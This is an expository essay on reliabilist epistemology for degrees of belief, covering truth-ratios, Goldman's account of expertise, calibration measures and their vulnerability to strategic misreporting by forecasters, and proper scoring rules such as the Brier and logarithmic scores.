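# Reliabilism for credences: calibration and accuracy as standards of probabilistic expertise

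## Reliability as a ratio of true beliefs, and why credences do not fit it

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the person formed it in a way that tends to lead to the truth. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. He later defined experts similarly, as people who hold more true beliefs about their field than most others do.

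Both ideas depend on sorting beliefs into true and false ones. Much expert opinion can't be sorted this way because it comes as probabilities. For example, a meteorologist gives a 70 percent chance of rain, or an AI researcher a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed other measures for probabilities, but they disagree about which, if any, plays the role that truth plays for beliefs. Another question is how much a good score on many small questions supports trusting an expert's probability on a single large one.

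### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, sought to explain justification without relying on similar notions, such as having good reasons. He argued that a belief can be unjustified even when its truth is guaranteed. In his example, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical theorem because of muddled reasoning. The theorem could not have been false, but Nelson's belief is still unjustified. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what caused the belief. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or careful reasoning, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization. He attributed this difference to how often the processes produce true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, compares a reliable process to a vending machine that usually delivers the item the customer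 selected, with a true belief as the counterpart of a successful delivery.

Goldman used "process" to mean a general procedure that takes certain mental states as inputs and yields beliefs as outputs. The procedure must be repeatable, because otherwise it could not have a statistical property such as yielding truths 80 percent of the time. *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (Dunn 2015) states the measure of reliability on which reliabilists broadly agree. This measure, the truth-ratio, is the share of true propositions among all those the process leads someone to believe.

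Suppose a birdwatcher identifies birds by song and forms 200 beliefs this way in one season, of which 184 are true. The truth-ratio is 184/200, or 0.92. The same birdwatcher also identifies distant hawks by silhouette and forms 50 beliefs, of which 28 are true, for a truth-ratio of 0.56. On Goldman's theory, the beliefs based on song are justified, including the 16 false ones, and the beliefs about hawks probably are not. Goldman accepts that a false belief can be justified, because a process need not be perfect to justify the beliefs it produces.

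He gave no exact threshold because he considered the ordinary notion of justification vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required truth-ratio below 1 and presumably well above 0.50. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpsed it from far off, because hurried looks at distant objects lead to more mistakes.

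Goldman also left vague whether the truth-ratio covers only the beliefs a process actually yields, or also those it would yield in realistic circumstances that never come about. The choice hardly matters for eyesight, because the two ratios will be close, but it becomes important for rare events. If someone uses a process exactly once and only actual beliefs count, its truth-ratio is either 1 or 0, depending on whether that one belief was true. A lucky guess would then count as justified and a careful mistake as unjustified.

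### Experts as people with many true beliefs

Goldman extended the emphasis on truth from single beliefs to people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing specialists to trust, so he needs to distinguish being an expert from having a reputation as one. He provisionally defines an expert in a domain as someone who has more true beliefs in it, fewer false beliefs, or both, than the vast majority of people.

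Goldman requires more of an expert than being better informed than most people. Suppose that, on 100 questions about volcanoes, most people hold 20 true beliefs and 15 false ones, with no opinion on the rest. A person with 80 true beliefs and 5 false ones is a plausible expert. A person with 20 true beliefs and 12 false ones has fewer false beliefs than most people, but Goldman would not call them an expert, because he also requires a minimum level of true belief that does not depend on how badly informed everyone else is. He further requires a capacity to find true answers to new questions in the domain. Someone who had memorized an encyclopedia article on volcanoes might meet the numerical conditions but be unable to answer questions about a newly active volcano.

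Other philosophers have objected to nearly every part of this. Eder and Brössel report in *Experts* that no definition of an expert is widely accepted. They discuss the difficulty that a fixed minimum might exclude Newton, if most of his beliefs about astrophysics were false by present standards. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce (2019) objects to the condition about false beliefs. A herbalist who suspends judgment about an experimental cancer drug has no false beliefs about it, while the oncologists testing it probably have several, but nobody should prefer the herbalist's advice. The objection seems right, and Croce notes that Goldman has considered requiring a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs instead, which would bring the definition close to the truth-ratio.

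These critics dispute which beliefs to count and how many are enough. A different problem arises when a person's opinions on the important questions are not beliefs that can be counted. Goldman recognized this case. His 2001 definition refers to "beliefs (or high degrees of belief)" in true propositions, and a 2018 version quoted by Croce has a similar parenthesis about high credences. How much the parenthesis helps depends on what a credence is.

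### A forecast of 10 percent

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 is absolute confidence that the proposition is true, and a credence of 0 is absolute confidence that it is false (Tang 2016, *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*). A commuter who is fairly sure that the train will be late might have a credence of 0.8 that it will. Someone who is as confident of heads as of tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads.

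In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put his credence that AI will kill all humans above 10 percent. CBS News reported it under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was more skeptical, and suggested that people who cannot keep all the considerations in their heads may "just make up a number".

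Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.10 that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and "catastrophe" is defined precisely enough that nobody will be able to dispute afterwards whether one occurred. A catastrophe would not show that she was wrong, because she never denied that one would happen. She gave it one chance in ten, and events with that probability sometimes happen. A century without a catastrophe would not prove her right either. If that outcome made her credence of 0.10 true, it would also make her colleagues' credences of 0.03 and 0.30 true, and the three numbers cannot all be right.

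The proposition that a catastrophe occurs by 2100 is either true or false. The credence is an attitude to that proposition and has no truth-value of its own, except perhaps when it is 0 or 1. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, makes the same point with two people who have credences of 0.9 and 0.2 that it is raining. If it is raining, the higher credence is plainly better in some respect, but it still seems odd to call one of them true and the other false.

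One could object that the forecaster's credence is an ordinary belief that the objective probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent, which is true or false if such a probability exists. Tang takes seriously the related proposal that a credence succeeds by matching an objective probability. But on this reading, whether the catastrophe happened would no longer settle whether the forecaster was right. She would have to be right about a quantity that nobody can observe and that some philosophers doubt exists for an event of this kind. A person can also be more confident of one thing than of another without holding any opinion about objective probabilities, so the forecaster's credence does not require such a belief.

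### Counting credences in true propositions

Although a credence is neither true nor false, the proposition it is assigned to is one or the other. The smallest change to reliabilism would therefore be to call a process reliable if a high share of the credences it produces are assigned to true propositions.

Tang refutes this with a case about rain. In a certain city it rains on 90 percent of days, and the people there know it. Every morning for 30 days, a process assigns a credence of 0.51 to rain that day, and it happens to rain every day. All 30 credences are in true propositions, so the process scores a perfect 1, and by the proposed test its credences are justified. But they are clearly unjustified, because anyone who knows how often it rains there should be much more confident of rain than of a coin landing heads.

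The argument does not depend on the lucky month, since a month without a dry day has a probability of only about 4 percent if the days are independent. In a typical month it would rain on 27 days, and the process would score 27/30, or 0.9, which is still above any threshold a reliabilist is likely to set. But the credence itself plays no part in the calculation, so replacing 0.51 with 0.9, or even 0.05, would not change the score.

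Tang considers the reply that justification has degrees, so a credence of 0.51 might be poorly justified but still better justified than one of 0.2. He accepts this comparison but objects that a credence of 0.9 in rain also seems better justified than one of 0.8, and 0.8 better than 0.51, while the proposal gives all three the same score.

Tang also mentions a more technical worry. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain will normally have a credence of 0.3 that it will not. Exactly one of these propositions is true, so a process that always yields such pairs has a truth ratio of one half, however good or bad it is. Tang suggests avoiding this by counting only credences above 0.5, since a credence of 0.7 in rain and one of 0.3 in no rain may be a single state of mind described twice.

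The restriction stops the double counting, but it also hides how forecasters differ. The forecaster's credence of 0.10 in a catastrophe is no longer counted, and her credence of 0.90 that there will be none is counted instead. If one rival gives a catastrophe 0.001 and another gives it 0.49, all three forecasters lean towards no catastrophe, so the count treats them as if they had simply answered "no". All three pass if no catastrophe occurs and fail if one does, yet a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care a great deal whether the right number was one in a thousand or nearly one in two.

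Goldman's parenthesis about high credences does slightly better. If "high" means 0.8 or more, a credence of 0.51 doesn't count, and the process in Tang's city gets no credit for its month of rain. But credences of 0.8 and 0.999 still count equally, and those in the middle of the scale don't count at all. Suppose a doctor gives a credence of 0.4 to a particular illness in each of 100 patients with the same ambiguous symptoms, and 40 of them turn out to have it. On the information available, this looks like excellent judgment, even though the doctor has no high credence in any true proposition about who is ill.

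### Processes, credences and people

Reliabilists have used the truth-ratio to judge whether processes are reliable, whether particular beliefs are justified, and whether people are experts. These judgments can differ, and a measure that works for one may not work for the others, so it helps to decide what a replacement is for before choosing one.

Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, describes two people, Aafira and Halim, who are both 90 percent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she has noticed that about nine in ten days that followed days like today were sunny, and Halim because he likes the sun. Only her credence seems justified, although both credences are in the same proposition and will prove equally accurate. Whether a credence is justified must therefore depend partly on how the person came to have it. Even a correct account of reliable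 processes may not fully explain justification. Pettigrew points out that Dunn offers only an account of reliability and leaves open whether a credence needs other merits to be justified.

Expertise also differs from having justified credences. A person who reads out the weather service's percentages each morning uses a very good process and may be justified in every credence it yields, but is not an expert on the weather. As Eder and Brössel explain, requiring a capacity to answer new questions excludes people who can succeed in a domain only by adopting what others believe. Conversely, an expert can have an unjustified credence on a particular question through vanity or wishful thinking. So when the forecaster's admirers point to her record, they offer evidence about her, but they need a further step to draw conclusions about the process behind her 10 percent credence or about whether that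 credence is justified.

Dunn explains why there is more than one candidate to replace the truth-ratio when reliabilism is applied to credences. A process that produces full beliefs with a high truth-ratio has two merits: most of its beliefs are true, and the confidence it produces fits how often it is right. A process that produces credences can have one merit without the other. The candidates are calibration, discrimination and accuracy. Calibration is the match between credences and frequencies, so that nine in ten of the propositions given a credence of 0.9 are true. Discrimination is the ability to give different credences to cases that turn out differently. Accuracy is the closeness of each credence to the truth-value of its proposition, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. In a city where it rains on 90 percent of days, a process that assigns 0.9 to rain every morning is perfectly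 calibrated in the long run but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be dry.

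## Calibration: whether credences match frequencies

Perfect calibration requires credences to match frequencies at every level of credence. Real records almost never meet this standard, so forecasters need a measure of how far a record falls short. Dunn uses the calibration score, one of two components of the Brier score, which measures accuracy. Sanders and Murphy derived the calibration score in the 1960s and 1970s.

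To calculate it, sort the propositions into groups by the credence they received. Suppose there are N propositions in all, and group j contains n_j propositions with credence b_j, of which a share r_j are true. Then:

calibration score = Σ_j (n_j/N)(r_j − b_j)²

The score is the average of the squared gaps between frequency and credence in each group, with larger groups counting for more. A score of 0 is perfect, and the worst possible score, 1, goes to someone who is certain of every falsehood and gives no credence to any truth.

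Suppose a political forecaster makes 100 forecasts and uses only three levels of credence.

| Credence | Forecasts | True | Frequency | Gap | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.0040 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 28 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035 |

The score is 0.0075. Its square root is about 0.087, so her credences typically miss the frequencies by about 9 percentage points.

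A reliability diagram, named for forecasters' other word for calibration, shows the direction of her mistakes, which the score does not. It plots frequency on the vertical axis against credence on the horizontal axis, so a perfectly calibrated record lies on the diagonal. This forecaster's points are at (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8). The first is above the diagonal because those events happened more often than she expected, and the last is below it because those events happened less often. A line through the points is flatter than the diagonal, the usual sign of overconfidence, because her credences are too close to 0 and 1.

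The expected calibration error, common in machine learning, instead averages the sizes of the gaps without squaring them, and comes to 0.075 here. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if a forecaster's calibration score goes to zero, so does the error under a large family of other penalties, so the choice among these penalties matters little in the long run. They also connect calibration to decisions. Suppose someone always acts as if the stated probability were correct, for example by taking an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is 0.3 or more. If the forecasts are calibrated, this person could not have done noticeably better over a long period by responding differently to any particular forecast value.

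### Ramsey's toadstools and van Fraassen's forecaster

Frank Ramsey proposed judging credences by frequencies in 1926, half a century before Goldman's theory. Tang (2025) reconstructs the proposal in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*. Ramsey imagined a person with the habit of inferring from a toadstool's yellow color that it is unwholesome. He took the habit as given, asked how confident the person should be, and answered that the degree of belief should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

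A single credence has no success rate, so Ramsey judged the habit that produced it by how close the habit's degree of belief is to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth. We can then "praise or blame opinions derivatively", according to the habits that produced them. This standard does not favor high credences. If 60 percent of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the best credence a habit could produce that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is 0.6, even when that toadstool turns out to be harmless.

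Tang notices an ambiguity about which toadstools to count. If most of the poisonous yellow ones grow out of sight, the proportion that are poisonous will be higher among all yellow toadstools than among those that people see and recognize as yellow. The second proportion seems more relevant to a reliabilist, because the habit operates only on toadstools that people notice.

In Van Fraassen's example in *Calibration* (1983), a weather forecaster who announces a 0.8 chance of rain has no reason to be ashamed if the day stays dry, but after a year people can ask how good her forecasts were. Van Fraassen thinks calibration plays the role for forecasts that truth plays for scientific theories. Scientists want theories that are both informative and true, but the more a theory says, the more likely it is to be false. Similarly, forecasters want credences that are both close to 0 or 1 and calibrated,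 but the first aim makes the second harder to achieve.

He supports the comparison with a small proof. Suppose the forecaster sorts days into types, knows how often it rains on days of each type, and announces that frequency. If the year's days are representative, she will be perfectly calibrated. For example, she might announce 0.8 for two types of day. If it rains on 24 of the 30 days of one type and 16 of the 20 days of the other, then it rains on 40 of the 50 days for which she announced 0.8, a frequency of 0.8.

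The reverse does not hold, as van Fraassen shows with another case. Over 100 days, it snows on 50, hails on 10 others, and never rains. Every day a forecaster gives 0.3 to rain, 0.5 to rain or snow, and 0.3 to rain or snow or hail. Of the 200 propositions with a credence of 0.3, 60 are true, and of the 100 with a credence of 0.5, 50 are true. She is perfectly calibrated, but her credences are absurd, since rain or snow or hail cannot be less likely than rain or snow.

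Her mistakes show up when the three kinds of proposition are grouped separately. She gave 0.3 to "rain", which was never true, and 0.3 to "rain, snow or hail", which was true on 60 percent of days. Calibration therefore depends on which propositions count as alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* reports that defenders of calibration treat judgments of similarity as part of a person's state of mind, alongside the credences, and do not claim there is a single correct grouping. Van Fraassen's test of rationality requires only that a person's credences could in principle be calibrated.

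### How little calibration can require

A person can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Dunn describes someone who has a credence of 0.5 in every proposition she considers and also in its negation. Exactly half of these propositions are true, so her calibration score is always 0, which means perfect calibration.

A forecaster who always states an event's base rate needs to know only how often the event occurs overall. The process that assigns 0.9 to rain every morning in a rainy city works this way. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly gives a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, and the other always says 50 percent. Both have a perfect calibration score of 0, but only the first discriminates between rainy and dry days, which people need to know to decide when to bring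 an umbrella.

Goldman considered calibration as a standard for credences in 1986 and rejected it because of a related problem. Suppose that 70 percent of the propositions on which a person has an opinion are true. If she gives every one of them a credence of 0.7, she is perfectly calibrated. But she is no more confident that she has two hands than that her favorite team will win on Saturday, and Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable. The case works only if she has no opinion about the negations of many of these propositions, because otherwise the share of truths would be closer to half. Dunn replies that, to be reliable, her credences would also have to match the frequencies in nearby situations that did not occur.

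These cases show that a good calibration score cannot establish expertise by itself, but they don't show that calibration is worthless. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) says that many people regard calibration as a minimum requirement for good forecasts, and reports Murphy and Winkler's finding that experienced weather forecasters generally meet it.

### What the theorems assume

Dawid asked what forecasters should think about their own calibration. He imagined a coherent Bayesian, someone whose credences obey the laws of probability and who updates them on everything learned so far. Each day this person states a probability of rain for the next day, then finds out whether it rained before making another forecast.

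The forecaster can be tested on any set of days, provided that the rule for choosing them uses only information available before each day's weather is known. Dawid proved that, if the set is infinite, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that the proportion of rainy days in the set and the average forecast for those days become arbitrarily close. One permitted set contains all the days with forecasts very near 0.3. The forecaster must therefore be certain that it will rain on about 30 percent of those days in the long run, and the same reasoning applies to every other forecast value.

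The proof depends on the daily error, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. In the forecaster's opinion, the expected error is always zero, because the forecast already takes account of everything known. The average of many errors tends to zero, as a gambler's average winnings per bet do when the bets are fair and the stakes are limited. Dawid also assumed countable additivity, which extends the addition law of probability to infinitely many events, but he doubted that his general conclusion depends on it.

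Dawid found this conclusion disturbing. If a forecaster has said "30 percent" on thousands of days and it has rained on only 20 percent of them, the sensible response is to say 20 percent in future when inclined to say 30. But a coherent Bayesian can't make this correction, because that record was already part of the evidence that led to the latest 30 percent. He took this as a reason to doubt that rationality always requires coherence.

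The statistician Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that coherence is a very weak constraint. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be surprised. Kadane also observed that the theorem applies to people who have decided in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, which no human could do. For a reliabilist, the important limitation is that the theorem describes the forecaster's confidence in her own calibration and gives nobody else a reason to share it.

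Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecasting system could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. For any system that calculates a definite forecast from the past, Oakes constructed a pattern of weather that depends on the forecasts and in which the probability of rain always differs from the forecast. For instance, the probability of rain is 0.7 when the forecast is 0.2, and 0.2 when the forecast is 0.8. The long-run frequencies therefore don't match the forecasts. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem because the coherent forecaster gives such weather a probability of zero. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but the result shows that no system of this kind can guarantee calibration without assumptions about the world.

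Oakes's construction requires the forecast to be predictable. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomize her forecasts can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. She needs no knowledge of the subject, only her past forecasts and their outcomes. As Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, such results usually assume an imaginary opponent who chooses the outcomes and can see everything the forecaster does except her random choices.

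A simple later version of the method shows why randomness helps. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 0.1. It has rained on 65 percent of the days when she said 0.6 and on 65 percent of the days when she said 0.7, so the lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high. For tomorrow she picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the sizes of the two errors. Rain would worsen the record for 0.6 but improve the record for 0.7, and a dry day would do the opposite. Since the opponent doesn't know which record tomorrow's weather will affect, neither outcome worsens her calibration much on average. She can always find such a pair or a forecast with no error so far, because a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low. Finer divisions than tenths reduce the remaining error.

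This result goes further than the case of someone who always states the base rate, because that person has to know the base rate. A person could build a calibrated record on rain, elections or share prices without understanding any of them. However, the method requires feedback after each forecast, so nobody could use it on a batch of questions that all resolve decades from now. It may also need a great many forecasts. According to *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), the bound that Foster and Vohra's method guarantees on total error grows with the number of forecasts raised to the power 2/3. The bound on average error therefore shrinks with the cube root of that number, and halving it takes eight times as many forecasts.

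### Sampling noise and bins

Even a forecaster who states exactly the right probabilities will usually have a calibration score above 0. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 0.5 by about 5 percentage points. The typical gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to half a point would take 10,000 tosses.

The forecaster with 100 political forecasts had a score of 0.0075. Suppose the true probabilities of her events were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, as she said, and the events were independent. Chance alone would then add b(1 − b)/N to her expected score for each group, for a total of (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.09)/100, or 0.0049. Her actual score is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. With 1,000 forecasts in the same proportions, chance would add only about 0.0005, and a score of 0.0075 would be hard to attribute to chance.

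Checking the calibration of low credences requires especially long records. Among 100 events with a probability of 0.01, one should happen on average, and among 100 with a probability of 0.02, two should. With only 100 forecasts, we can hardly tell a forecaster whose credences are right from one whose credences are off by a factor of two.

Sorting forecasts by their exact values causes another difficulty. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) describe events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states each probability exactly will almost never use the same number twice, so each forecast forms its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1. Her expected calibration error is at least 1/3, however many forecasts she makes. If she said 0.5 every time instead, her error would fall towards zero as she made more forecasts.

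The usual remedy is to group nearby forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. But wide bins can hide mistakes. Suppose half the forecasts in that bin are 0.61 and come true 69 percent of the time, while the other half are 0.69 and come true 61 percent of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.65, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated even though the events she considers more likely happen less often. Narrower bins would reveal the mistake, but each would contain fewer forecasts, so the observed frequencies would be noisier.

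Sharp bin boundaries also make the result unstable, as Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. If someone gives 0.5 to two propositions and one is true, the calibration error is 0. A negligible change in the credences, to 0.499 and 0.501, can put the propositions in separate bins and raise the error to about 0.5. Researchers have developed smoother measures that avoid such jumps. For an ordinary reliability diagram, a reader needs to know at least how many forecasts are in each bin and whether the result holds with different bins.

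### Scores that reward misreporting

Sampling noise also gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to hide what she knows. If the true probabilities of the 100 political events are again 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and she reports them honestly, her expected calibration score is 0.0049. If she instead reports the average, 0.545, for every event, it falls to about 0.0016, because luck averages out better in one large group than in three smaller ones. Hartline and colleagues prove that this strategy works against all previously known calibration measures. Replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, and often reduces it.

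They propose a measure that removes this advantage when all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes. It divides the forecasts into two bins at a cut-off, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes within each bin, and squares each total. The error is the sum of the two squares divided by the square of the number of forecasts, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Luck adds the same expected amount to this error whatever the forecaster reports, so no report has a lower expected error than an honest one. In the political example, the honest forecaster and the one who always says 0.545 both have an expected error of 0.0016. If the events are a random sample, honest reporting alone has the lowest expected error.

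Forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go can also improve their calibration by misreporting their credences. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence of three-day blocks: a fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this pattern says 0.5, 0 and 1, but by chance it will usually rain on slightly more or less than half of the days she gives 0.5. A dishonest forecaster can correct for this by saying 0.5 a second time in each block, on the dry second day if it rained on the first, and on the wet third day if it didn't. It then rains on exactly half of the days she gives 0.5, and her calibration is perfect. In a real tournament, someone whose 70 percent forecasts have come true too rarely could similarly enter 70 percent on a few questions whose answers are almost certainly yes.

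Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the existing calibration measures they examined could reward misreporting of this kind. Accuracy measures such as the Brier score do not, but they penalize even someone who states the exact probability of every coin toss, so they do not measure calibration alone. Haghtalab and colleagues propose averaging a smoothed calibration error over every possible subset of the days. A deliberate mistake on Tuesday cannot reliably cancel Monday's bad luck, because many subsets contain only one of the two days. Under this measure, honest forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a low error on this measure no longer guarantees good results for people who act on the forecasts as stated.

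Gokul and colleagues proved in 2026 that no calibration measure can completely remove the incentive to misreport when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. The proof covers every measure that, given enough data, approaches zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Their example is a run of fair coin tosses followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, every toss comes up tails, and a forecaster who honestly gave heads a probability of 0.5 each time looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 0.5 about the certain events, exactly half of her 0.5 forecasts will come true. With 20 tosses, the chance of this opportunity is about one in a million. The paper also constructs measures under which the largest possible gain from misreporting, relative to the honest score, shrinks almost exponentially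 as the number of forecasts grows.

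## Proper scoring rules: how the accuracy of a credence is measured

Calibration scores allow misreporting because they are calculated over groups of forecasts, where one mistake can cancel another. A scoring rule scores each credence separately, using only the credence and whether the proposition is true. S(x, 1) is the score of a credence x in a true proposition, and S(x, 0) is its score in a false one. If the rule measures inaccuracy, lower scores are better, so S(x, 1) should fall as x rises towards 1 and S(x, 0) should rise.

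### From the linear score to the Brier score

The simplest rule is the linear score, which is the distance between the credence and the truth-value. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.3 if the proposition is true and 0.7 if it is false. Goldman used this measure in several works, as Dunn notes, but it has a serious fault.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and wonders which number x would score best. Given her credence, the expected linear score of x is

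0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x

Her expected score falls as x, the credence she reports, rises. She expects a score of 0.42 if she reports her actual credence of 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reports 1. Since lower scores are better, she does best to report that rain is certain. By the same reasoning, she should report any credence above 0.5 as 1 and any credence below 0.5 as 0.

The Brier score squares the distance, which makes large errors cost disproportionately more. The expected score becomes

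0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

This is lowest when x is 0.7. She now expects a score of 0.21 if she says 0.7 and 0.30 if she says 1. The 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the rain, and no choice of x can remove it.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every credence p from 0 to 1, a forecaster minimizes the expected score p·S(x, 1) + (1 − p)·S(x, 0) only by honestly reporting x = p. If other reports can tie with p but never beat it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

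Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty only in people who want the best expected score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, points out that risk-averse forecasters do better by moving their answers towards even odds, and that these rules also don't guarantee honest reports from people who care about their rank. In a tournament with a prize only for first place, for example, exaggerating a forecast may be worth the risk.

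Philosophers want strict propriety even when nobody reports a credence. Levinstein (2017) explains in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that without it, a person could have a credence of 0.7 and also think that a different credence would be more accurate. But he doubts that the idea of closeness to the truth is enough to justify the requirement, since the linear score also measures closeness and is not strictly proper.

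The linear score gives absurd results even when nobody is trying to exploit it, which is one reason to reject it. In Levinstein's example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each color has a total linear score of 4/3 whichever ball comes out. A person with a credence of 0 in all three colors gets a better (lower) score of 1, although one of the colors must come out.

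Another reason to use strictly proper rules goes back to Ramsey's remark about toadstools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a test that Williams and Pettigrew drew from it. If someone must give the same credence to every proposition in a set, the most accurate credence should be the proportion of them that are true. The linear score fails this test because a credence of 1 scores best whenever more than half of the propositions are true. Williams and Pettigrew proved that, among continuous rules that add up the scores of separate credences, all and only the strictly proper ones pass.

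### The logarithmic score and small probabilities

The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. It is also strictly proper. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a score of about 0.61 from saying 0.7 and 0.76 from saying 0.9.

The two rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely. If she gave it a credence of 0.01, her Brier score is 0.9801 and her logarithmic score is 4.6. If she gave it 0.0001, her Brier score rises only to 0.9998, while her logarithmic score doubles to 9.2. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but a credence of 0 in something that happens has an infinite logarithmic score, which makes the forecaster's average infinite however accurate her other forecasts are.

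The rules also disagree about how bad it is to be slightly wrong about a rare event. Suppose the right probability of a disaster is 1 percent. The extra loss from a different number is the expected score of that number minus the expected score of 1 percent. For a right probability p and a stated probability x:

extra Brier loss = (x − p)²

extra logarithmic loss = p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

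| Stated probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

If the true probability of an event is 1 percent, credences of 10 percent and 0.1 percent are both wrong by a factor of ten. Their losses can be compared by how much each one's expected loss exceeds that of a 1 percent credence. The excess Brier loss is the square of the credence's difference from the true probability. The differences are 9 and 0.9 percentage points, so the first loss is 100 times the second. The excess logarithmic loss depends on ratios instead. It is 0.01 × ln(0.1) + 0.99 × ln(1.1), or about 0.071, for 10 percent, and 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.991), or about 0.014, for 0.1 percent, so the first loss is only about five times the second.

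Someone who calls the disaster impossible has a much smaller expected Brier loss than someone who gives it a 10 percent chance. But on the logarithmic score, calling it impossible is the worst possible answer.

### Scores as averages over decisions

The statistician Mark Schervish proved a theorem in 1989 that explains this disagreement. Levinstein introduces it with an example in which Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 4 units without an umbrella and 1 with one. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with an umbrella and nothing without one. With a credence x in rain, she expects to lose 4x without the umbrella and 2 − x with it, so she should take it if x is above 2/5.

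Alice's decision depends only on whether her credence is above or below 2/5. If her credence is below 2/5 and it rains, she loses 3 units that she could have saved. If it is above 2/5 and the day is dry, she loses 2 that she could have saved. Dividing these avoidable losses by their total of 5 gives 3/5 and 2/5. The resulting scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, because credences of 0.41 and 0.99 lead to the same choice and so to the same score.

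Other decisions have other thresholds. A precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/50. In general, at a threshold t, the avoidable loss is 1 − t for failing to act when the event happens and t for acting when it doesn't. Schervish's rule adds up these losses over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) for each:

S(x, 1) = ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − t)w(t) dt

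S(x, 0) = ∫ from 0 to x of t·w(t) dt

The first integral starts at x because, if the event happens, a person with credence x wrongly fails to act at every threshold above x. With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the logarithmic score. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule corresponds to some choice of weights. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a rule is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

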